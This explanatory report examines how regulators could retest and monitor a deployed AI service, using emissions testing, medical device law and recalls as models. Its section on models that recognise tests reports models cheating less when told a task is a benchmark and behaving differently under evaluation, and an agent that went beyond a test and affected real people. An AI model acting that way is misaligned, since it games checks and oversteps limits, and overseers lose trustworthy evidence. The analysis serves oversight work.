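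Recent rounds of emissions testing have found few outright failures. *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (JRC, 2024) reports that in 2023 no vehicle failed the standard laboratory and road tests, and one failed the durability test, which checks whether emissions stay within the limits as a car ages. National programmes are also small. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA, 2025) reported on 33 vehicles, ranging from petrol cars to lorries and buses.

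The JRC measured high emissions in unusual conditions. Some petrol engines produced a lot of carbon monoxide because they burn extra fuel under heavy load, which manufacturers say protects the engine. One diesel car produced more nitrogen oxides at high altitude, where it switched off part of its emissions control. The JRC traced every such case to a strategy that a national authority had checked and, in principle, approved. Some older approvals may not have been lawful. According to ICCT, EU court rulings of July 2022 mean that nothing can justify a defeat device that operates for most of the year in normal driving, which makes many existing diesel strategies illegal.

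A retest can show that the original approval was too generous, even if the manufacturer has changed nothing. To prevent this, a regulator should ask for a list of every condition in which the product behaves differently before approving it. For an AI service, that list would include filters that weaken answers on certain subjects, as Claude Fable 5's filters did at launch.

### Repeating the approval tests on a live AI service

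Suppose the regulator approved the model that reads referral letters on the condition that no more than 1% of letters result in a dangerous error, such as marking an urgent case as routine. To check this later, the regulator sends letters through the live service and has doctors grade the answers.

As in identity tests, the test letters should come from ordinary accounts, the equivalent of borrowed cars. The EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities the powers in the EU's general product law, including the power to obtain samples under a cover identity, and lets them use that power remotely. A hospital could also mix test letters with its real ones, as long as its staff can remove the invented patients before anyone books them an appointment.

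A retest needs new letters because the provider may have trained the model on the old ones. But letters collected later may be harder, and a lower score would then be weak evidence that the model had changed. The regulator can avoid this problem by collecting 10,000 letters at approval, dividing them randomly into ten batches, using two for the approval test and sealing the other eight for retests. Random division makes the batches about equally difficult. Each batch can be used only once, because the test sends its letters to the provider's servers, and the provider could then train the model on them.

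The sealed letters will slowly go out of date as patients and medical practice change, so each retest should also include recent letters. If the service does worse on both sets, the software has probably changed. If it does worse only on the recent letters, the patients or the letters have probably changed, and the product may no longer comply even though the provider hasn't changed it.

The regulator should also choose the test conditions at random, including the time of day, the hospital's name in the prompt, the reseller and the number of letters sent at once. Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault depended partly on how many requests a server was processing together, so a test run when traffic was low could have missed it.

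It makes more sense to link the number of retests to the number of releases than to follow the vehicle quota. Forty thousand customers of a hosted service may all be using the same version, and a month later they may all be using another.

### How many letters a retest needs

The regulator wants to distinguish a service that still makes dangerous errors in 1% of letters from one whose rate has doubled to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the approved failure rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate it wants to detect, the number of letters is approximately

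*n* = [ (1.645 √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) ]².

The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.842 to the 80% power. With 0.01 and 0.02, the top of the fraction is 0.164 + 0.118 and the bottom is 0.01, which gives about 790 letters. A compliant service should fail about eight of them and one with a 2% failure rate about 16, so the regulator raises the alarm at 13 failures. Because failures come in whole numbers, the false alarm rate is 5.8% rather than 5%. With 850 letters and an alarm at 14 failures, the false alarm rate and the power both come very close to their targets.

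| Approved failure rate | Rate to detect | Letters needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | about 70 |
| 1% | 3% | about 240 |
| 1% | 2% | about 790 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |

Rare failures take many tests to measure, even when they matter most. The letters must also all be different, because a model that misreads a letter once will often misread it again. Sending 79 letters ten times each therefore gives much less information than sending 790 different letters.

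The formula treats 1% as a fixed legal limit. If the regulator instead wants to know whether the service has become worse than the approved version, the regulator must allow for uncertainty in the original result. A model that failed 20 of 2,000 letters at approval could have had a true failure rate from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Comparing two samples of equal size takes about 1,800 letters in each.

Grading the answers takes more time than sending the letters. If two doctors each spend three minutes on every answer, grading 790 answers takes 79 hours of doctors' time. To retest every release from a provider that updates its product every two weeks, the regulator would need about 20,500 letters a year.

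The regulator can save some of this work by stopping early, as emissions testers do. It could grade 300 letters first and stop if it finds no more than one failure. A service with a failure rate of 2% would pass this first stage less than 2% of the time. A service with a rate of 1% would pass 20% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.3% would pass 77% of the time, so the saving is greatest for providers that are well inside the limit.

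### Which version the evaluator tested

Outside evaluators often test general-purpose models before release, when the provider may still be changing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore states which versions were unreleased. In one study of misbehaviour, AISI tested Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4 ...". In a later study, it tested Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release snapshots of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can see from this label that the released model may differ from the snapshot, but they cannot use it to check whether it does.

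The product tested can differ from the one in service in its safeguards as well as its model. In 2026 the institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with the safeguards for Anthropic's general release models switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In an account of other incidents, Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. It is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but the result does not describe the service most customers use. A regulator that approved the model together with its safeguards therefore needs a separate test with them on.

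An evaluator could remove most of the doubt by publishing the hash of the release record for the version it tested, along with the dates, the means of access, the reasoning effort and the safeguards in force. Anyone with the released version's record could compare the hashes. If they differed, the evaluator could repeat part of the test on the released version.

The Mythos 5 test also shows a danger in retesting agents, AI systems that can act as well as answer. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which is no longer its standard practice. A regulator that retests a live agent cannot always replace its email or payment tools with a simulation, because those tools are part of the product. The regulator should at least use accounts and recipients it controls, and limit what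 the agent can reach.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's cars could detect an emissions test only because they ran software written for that purpose. A capable language model may detect that it is being tested without anyone having intended it, and its test answers may then be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems were weakening. The paper behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

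Such thoughts matter only if they change what the model does, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. An official retest could therefore make a product look either better or worse than it is.

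*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when its instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The task was designed to tempt the model to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs without the mention and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This comparison used a single artificial task, and peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative.

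cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Evaluators also cannot identify the affected runs just by reading the model's reasoning, since Anthropic has reported that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

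All these results come from tests of conduct, such as whether an agent respects a restriction. A model that reads one referral letter and returns a priority has fewer clues that it is being tested, so recognition is probably a smaller problem for tests of medical accuracy. A regulator can check by sending the same letters twice, once in the hospital's usual format and once with a heading that announces a test. If the failure rate is clearly lower with the heading, the model performs differently when told it is being tested, and the regulator should not rely on any test that the model might recognise. If the rates are the same, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests. As the JRC did with cars, the regulator should therefore first try its method on a model deliberately trained to behave differently in tests.

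A ban like Article 13(5) would be hard to enforce against a tendency that the model picked up in training. The article forbids manufacturers from designing products that alter their performance in tests, and an AI provider could truthfully reply that nobody had designed this behaviour. It would be better to limit the difference between performance in tests and in ordinary use, whatever its cause. For the referral model, the rule might be that the failure rate in ordinary use can be at most half a percentage point higher than in official tests. To enforce it, the regulator would need graded results from thousands of real letters as well as its own test results.

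## Monitoring performance and incidents in use

Only the hospitals that use the model can supply graded results from thousands of real letters. A provider that continuously collects these results, along with reports of harm, can find problems that inspections and tests usually miss. An unchanged system may become less accurate because its users or their data have changed. A failure may also be too rare to appear in any affordable test.

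### Changing patients and rare failures

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned staff about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As Finlayson and colleagues explained in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the software was raising too many false alarms. Comparing hashes could not have revealed the problem, because the cause lay outside the software. Repeating the original tests on stored records would have given the original scores.

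*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such changes. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients, and concept drift is a change in the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the correct answer. The referral model would face covariate shift if the hospital opened a children's clinic, and concept drift if a new drug made a once urgent condition easy to control. Tests before authorisation are poorly suited to finding either. The FDA asked for advice on monitoring in 2025. According to *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025), it noted that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

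A provider can watch for some of these changes without grading any answers. For example, a hospital might send 5,000 letters a month, or about 1,150 a week, with the model normally marking 10% of them as urgent. If only chance affects the weekly share, it will fall between 8.2% and 11.8% in most weeks. A week at 13% is a reason to have doctors grade a sample, since the patients may be sicker or the model may be marking too many letters as urgent. This check misses concept drift that leaves the share of urgent letters the same.

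If the model makes a certain dangerous error once in 10,000 letters, a retest with 790 letters has less than an 8% chance of including it. Twenty hospitals of the same size would produce about ten such errors a month, but the provider will learn of them only if somebody notices and reports them.

### The monitoring cycle for medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for post-market surveillance. Articles 83 to 86 describe a cycle:

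1. Plan. The manufacturer writes down which data it will collect, which thresholds will prompt it to reassess the device's benefits and risks, and how it will trace devices that need correcting. For the referral model, one threshold might be a 1% rate of dangerous errors in the letters that doctors review.
2. Data. The manufacturer must gather data actively throughout the device's life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. Its sources include incident reports, users' feedback, published research and experience with similar devices.
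3. Analysis. The manufacturer uses the data to update its risk assessment, clinical evaluation and instructions, and to look for trends. A separate article requires it to report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents that could affect the balance of benefits and risks.
4. Periodic report. Makers of the lowest-risk devices update their report when necessary. The others write a periodic safety update report, at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for the riskier classes IIb and III. It must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device.
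5. Action. If the analysis reveals a need for correction or prevention, the manufacturer must act and inform the authorities and, where one is involved, the notified body.

A yearly report suits a device that stays the same all year. If the provider updates the referral model every fortnight, the report covers 26 versions. Suppose 25 of them make dangerous errors in 1% of letters and one makes them in 5%. With equal use, the average for the year is 1.15%, which is close enough to 1% to hide the worse version. The provider therefore needs to calculate the rate for each version.

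Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The manufacturer must normally report one within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if a patient has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration, and within 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. A provider that updates its system every two weeks could meet the 15-day deadline and still have replaced the version involved before the authority read the report.

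### Incident reports and ordered studies in the United States

The FDA requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain incidents, and publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. As Babic and colleagues explain, a manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would likely cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

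The agency can also require a manufacturer to study its device in use, either as a condition of approval or by a later order under section 522 of US device law. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) gives heart implants and automated insulin delivery systems as examples of devices that may need such studies. A section 522 study can start as late as 15 months after the order. By then, a product updated every two weeks would have changed about 32 times, so the order would have to specify how the manufacturer should handle new versions.

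### What reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers warn that this does not mean either product is unsafe, since the manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of reports.

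Many reports lacked basic information, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The four fields that Babic and colleagues measured did not include software version. The FDA's standard form has no separate box for it, although a complete unique device identifier gives the version of stand-alone software. Otherwise, an investigator could use the date of the event to find the version in the manufacturer's release log, but about a third of the reports on AI devices give no event date.

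The categories can mislead too. Reporters classified two events as deaths, but their reports contained no sign that the glucose monitor had caused either. In another case, heart analysis software missed a patient's disease and the manufacturer reported an injury, but after investigating, it attributed the error to a human analyst. A product with few reports can still have a serious fault. One monitoring platform had only two reports, both describing emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

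Some failures would never appear in a report about one patient. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and 30 turn out to have it. The device has greatly overestimated the group's risk, but no single patient's result proves a malfunction. Babic and colleagues also point out that doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it without filing a report. They suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on new training data and changed conditions of use. For a product that changes every fortnight, each update would cover six or seven versions.

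### How soon recalls follow

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Of these events, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events. Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for those with validation.

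Ren, Zheng and colleagues' *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) followed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The researchers also searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Searching by name may have missed some reports, but the result suggests that public incident reports are a poor early warning. Problems with how people used the device, such as not using the software as the manufacturer expected, were associated with a higher risk of recall, though the estimate was very uncertain.

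Lin, Jain and colleagues' *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%. Both shares were lower than for other 510(k) devices. This may be because AI devices are safer or because their failures are harder to recognise, but gaps in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, make it impossible to tell which.

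Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. This omission matters most for hosted products, because their providers can fix a fault overnight, and a dangerous version could be released and replaced without appearing in any of these figures.

### The 2026 move towards oversight after authorisation

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, deals with devices that may keep changing. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorisation if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Besides repeating benchmark tests, the manufacturer might have clinicians review samples of the device's output and watch for declining performance.

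The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model that their device depends on. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists contracts and technical controls as possible methods. As one such control, a manufacturer could run some of the black-box tests described earlier and compare the results with the model developer's notices.

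The case for the exchange is that no test before release can cover everything people will type into a generative system. Lenz adds that the FDA's quality rule requires new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but such a device's performance may drift without any distinct change. However, patients face the extra uncertainty until monitoring produces results, which would take a long time under the present reporting system. The exchange therefore makes sense only if the manufacturer must measure performance by a deadline and faces a consequence for missing it. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would provide both the deadline and the consequence.

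These ideas are not yet policy, and the FDA's announcement leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers to carry them out. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new powers, and reports that the agency has been reluctant to make this exchange in the past even though its guidance allows it. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of the roughly 1,450 AI devices the FDA had authorised used generative AI.

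Britain is considering similar changes. In September 2025 its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The commission published its recommendations a year later, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposed system of staged authorisation. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the regulator would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed well. The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life and a public, searchable record of incidents.

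HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* says that manufacturers would report more regularly on performance and have a set process for reporting a decline. They could be fined for breaking the law. Contracts would divide monitoring between manufacturer and hospital, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* says that many clinicians do not know the scheme already covers AI devices.

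The government has yet to respond formally. Staged authorisation would be especially useful for a frequently updated product if each major version had to pass through the supervised stage. Otherwise, the provider could gain full authorisation with one model and then replace it. Harvey (2026) also argues in *Sharp focus* that monitoring will benefit patients and developers only if somebody enforces and funds it properly.

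### Monitoring built into vehicles

In-service emissions tests sample only a few cars from each family, but Euro 7, the EU's new emissions standard, requires a monitor in every car. The monitor tracks exhaust emissions during driving, records when they are too high and alerts the driver. Inspectors can read the data through the diagnostic port, and the car can also send data wirelessly.

Under the EU's 2024 timetable, Euro 7 applies to new types of car and van from 29 November 2026 and to all new ones a year later. Hardly any cars on the road have the system yet, so it is too early to judge how well it works. The manufacturer supplies both the sensors and the software that interprets their readings, so authorities will still need independent road tests like those that exposed Volkswagen.

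UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver must take over when asked. The car must record events such as switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and an emergency manoeuvre. For each event, an investigator must be able to identify the R157SWIN or the software versions present at the time. The manufacturer must also monitor incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority.

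Recording the software version with each event is a good idea for AI services too. The version is more useful than the R157SWIN because one R157SWIN, like the steering number 79-A, may cover several builds.

In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, report serious occurrences promptly and send regular summaries. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice of it, so this one could not be in force before 2027.

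In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. The report form includes a field for the version of the automated system, but a company may ask the agency to keep this confidential. When the version is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether an update made the vehicles safer.

### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

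Articles 12, 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act create a similar system for high-risk AI. Like the other high-risk duties, they do not apply yet.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and support the provider's monitoring. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the software version. A regulator could reasonably argue that a log without the version does little to help anyone spot a substantial modification, but an explicit requirement to record it would be safer.

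Providers and the organisations using their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for medicine. If the referral model marks a cancer patient's letter as routine, the hospital may not discover the mistake until nine months later.

Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and must check that the system still complies. This duty applies even if nobody has changed the system. Much of the data will have to come from the organisations using the system, which must monitor it and tell the provider about risks.

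Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death, serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure. Under this article, providers of AI in medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law covers the other harms.

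Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider of a hosted model will often want to repair a dangerous fault within hours, so it should first save a working copy of the faulty version and its release record.

The EU's voluntary code of practice asks providers of the most capable general-purpose models to identify the model involved when they report a serious incident to the Commission's AI Office. A name alone would not be enough, because a provider can give two models the same name, as OpenAI did with "GPT-5.6 Sol".

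### What links an incident to a version

*From model failure to system harm* proposes a standard set of entries for reports on medical AI, including the product and version, the input, the output, what the user did next, the severity and, where possible, the number of uses. An investigator needs further details for a hosted model.

| Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Time of the request, with time zone | Find the release that was live |
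| Request number | Match the hospital's record with the provider's log |
| Hash of the release record | Identify the exact weights, prompt, filters and software |
| Server and reseller | Find routing faults and faulty machines |
| Input, retrieved documents, settings and random seed | Run the request again on a saved copy |
| Answer, and what the user did with it | See whether the error reached a patient |
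| Harm, and the date somebody noticed it | Judge the severity and search for similar cases |
| Number of uses of that version | Turn a count of incidents into a rate |

A doctor cannot be expected to know most of this. The service should therefore attach the time, the request number and the hash to every answer, and the hospital's software should store them with the patient's record. The doctor then only has to describe what went wrong. The report gives the request number and the hash, so patients' details can stay at the hospital.

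Recording which server produced each answer would have helped with Anthropic's routing fault in 2025. Affected users had asked for Claude Sonnet 4, so a report naming only that model would have been accurate but would not have helped locate the fault. If the complaints had also identified the server, investigators could have seen that many of the bad answers came from the same group of machines.

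### When every update restarts the count

Once reports identify the version, the provider can count failures and uses separately for each one. Suppose one version of the referral model handles 3,000 letters without a dangerous error. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no error would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%, by the same formula used for sampling servers. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. When no errors have been seen, dividing 3 by the number of uses gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

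| Letters without a dangerous error | Highest rate still plausible | Time for a hospital with 5,000 letters a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 years |

The calculation assumes that staff notice every error. If they notice only half, 3,000 letters without a reported error give roughly as much evidence as 1,500, and the error rate could be as high as 1 in 500.

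With an update every fortnight, the hospital sends only about 2,300 letters to each version. If every update restarts the count, no version can be shown to have an error rate below about 1 in 770, even if the model never makes a mistake. Pooling a year's 60,000 letters would lower that limit to 1 in 20,000, but only if all 26 versions had the same error rate. One bad version could easily go unnoticed in the total. A version with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 would have a 32% chance of making no errors in its fortnight.

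More users would help, since 13 hospitals of this size send 30,000 letters in a fortnight. A provider with fewer customers could carry evidence over from one version to the next. Before release, it would run the new version on the last 30,000 letters and compare the priorities the two versions assigned. If these differed for 150 letters, two doctors spending three minutes each per letter could check them in 15 hours of combined time. Grading all 30,000 this way would take 3,000 hours. If none of the differences were dangerous, the old version's record would largely apply to the new one, at least for similar letters.

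Some disagreements will be random, and the provider can measure how many by running the old version twice. When an update changes too many answers for doctors to check, the regulator could require the provider to keep the old version in service for longer, while allowing urgent security patches.

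## Correcting a system that no longer matches

A regulator may learn of a mismatch from a hash, a black-box test, a retest or an incident report. The regulator and the provider then have five tasks:

1. Confirm the mismatch. The regulator repeats the check and compares the result with the provider's deployment log. It should also look for mistakes in its own release record, such as an authorised update that nobody entered.
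2. Classify it as a harmless difference, an undeclared change or an unsafe change.
3. Contain it. The provider stops the new version from spreading, sends requests to an earlier version or switches off the affected function.
4. Correct it. The provider restores the approved version or gets approval for the new one, and deals with any harm already done.
5. Inform users and authorities what changed, when it changed and what they should do.

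| Class | Example for the referral model | What should follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless difference | The provider split the weights into smaller files, which changed the hashes but none of the numbers | The provider has the record corrected |
| Undeclared change | The provider moved to 4-bit weights without telling anyone, and the reference tests show no loss | The provider restores the approved version until the regulator has decided |
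| Unsafe change | A new prompt makes the model mark urgent letters as routine | The provider contains the change at once and warns the hospitals |

It is often necessary to contain a change before classifying it. Suppose 20 hospitals each send 5,000 letters a month, and an update raises the rate of dangerous errors from 1% to 5%. A week spent classifying the change first would add more than 900 dangerous errors, or about 130 a day. If errors could injure people, the regulator should treat an unexplained change as unsafe until the provider shows otherwise.

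Restoring the approved version does not correct the answers the faulty one has already given. After five days, the faulty version would have sorted nearly 17,000 letters. The provider should run those letters through the approved version, and doctors should check any whose priority changes, starting with those that move from routine to urgent.

If the fault is in the approved version, as in the Volkswagen case, restoring that version won't correct it, and the manufacturer has to develop a new version.

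### Recalls and withdrawn approvals in EU vehicle law

Article 14 of EU Regulation 2018/858 requires a manufacturer to immediately correct, withdraw or recall a vehicle that is non-compliant or was approved on the basis of incorrect data. The manufacturer must also immediately give the authority that granted the approval details of the fault and of its own response. If the risk is serious, it must inform the market surveillance authorities as well.

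When a market surveillance authority finds the problem, the manufacturer must remove any serious risk without delay and correct other faults within a reasonable period set by the authority. If the manufacturer does too little, or the risk requires rapid action, national authorities must restrict sales or registration, or order a withdrawal or recall. Other member states must take similar measures if neither they nor the Commission objects within a month. A hosted model updated every two weeks would have changed twice by then, so AI regulators would need to agree within days.

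Under Article 31(7), if the manufacturer's cars no longer match the approved type, the approval authority must either make sure that the manufacturer follows its production controls or withdraw the approval. An approval also becomes invalid if it turns out to have been granted on the basis of falsified test results or because data that would have led to a refusal was withheld. If only one variant or version is affected, the rest of the type keeps its approval. The manufacturer cannot take the same type to another country's authority after a withdrawal.

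Withdrawing an approval stops sales of new cars but does not repair those already on the road, so the authority also needs the power to order a recall. With a hosted model, a withdrawal could cut off every existing user at once. A hospital that relied on the referral model would need time to arrange for staff to sort the letters instead.

### Tesla's recall by over-the-air update

American car makers certify the safety of their own vehicles, so Tesla's 2023 recall of its driver-assistance software concerned a safety defect rather than a departure from an approved version. It still illustrates how a regulator can check a correction sent to cars over the air.

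The road safety agency NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's system for assisting with speed and steering, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall covering an estimated 2,031,220 cars. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla told owners that a free update would start reaching some cars on or shortly after that day. The update made warnings larger on some models, monitored drivers more strictly in certain situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention.

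According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had completed the recall on 1,821,966 cars, or 90%, by the end of March 2024. By the end of 2025 it had completed 98.8%, which left nearly 24,000 cars outstanding.

These figures show how many cars had the update, not whether it made them safer. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened an investigation into that question on 25 April 2024. The agency set out its concerns in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

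- Twenty crashes had involved cars with the update installed.
- In the agency's own tests with the cabin camera covered, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
- One part of the remedy, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could turn it on and off, even while driving.
- Tesla had released other updates, aimed at crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, without including them in the recall.

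Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because cars with the update may have driven a very long way. NHTSA therefore asked for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the update. It also asked for each car's software version, the date it installed the remedy, and all related changes made since July 2023 or planned for the next 120 days. An AI regulator checking a correction would need the same information, with the number of requests in place of mileage.

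NHTSA relied on simpler evidence when it closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), Tesla had released software updates in early 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Owners may have grown used to the braking and stopped reporting it, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the updates worked. The agency's other reason for closing the case was that the braking had shown little danger to drivers.

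### Corrections and recalls of medical devices

The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* distinguishes a correction, which repairs or modifies a device where it is, from a removal, which moves it elsewhere. Either is a recall if the product violates the law and the agency would otherwise take legal action. A software recall is usually a correction, so the device doesn't have to be returned.

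The agency assigns each recall to one of three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause harm.

A manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must report the correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it. If the fault falls into Class III, the manufacturer only has to keep a record. Almost all recalls are voluntary, but if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell users to stop using it. The agency can later extend the order to include a recall.

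The manufacturer also checks whether its customers received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the recall, it contacts all of them, some of them (as few as 2%) or none. The FDA ends the recall once it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts.

In the EU, an action that a manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident is called a field safety corrective action. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must report the action to the authorities before carrying it out, unless the action has to be immediate. The manufacturer must also send users a field safety notice to identify the devices, explain the danger and tell them what to do. If the manufacturer does not correct the problem in time, its notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

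### An insulin pump app that needed two fixes

Tandem Diabetes Care makes an insulin pump that patients can monitor and partly control from an iPhone app. On 12 February 2024 the company released version 2.7 of the app. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that the new version could crash and restart repeatedly, using the pump's Bluetooth connection each time. This could drain the battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

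Tandem first noticed the problem when more customers called about their batteries, according to MedTech Dive. On 18 March, 35 days after the faulty release, the company started the recall and released version 2.7.1, which it described as containing overall performance updates. That description gave customers no reason to install the update quickly. On 26 March Tandem sent them an urgent letter asking them to install it. By 15 April the company had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, and the FDA classified it as Class I.

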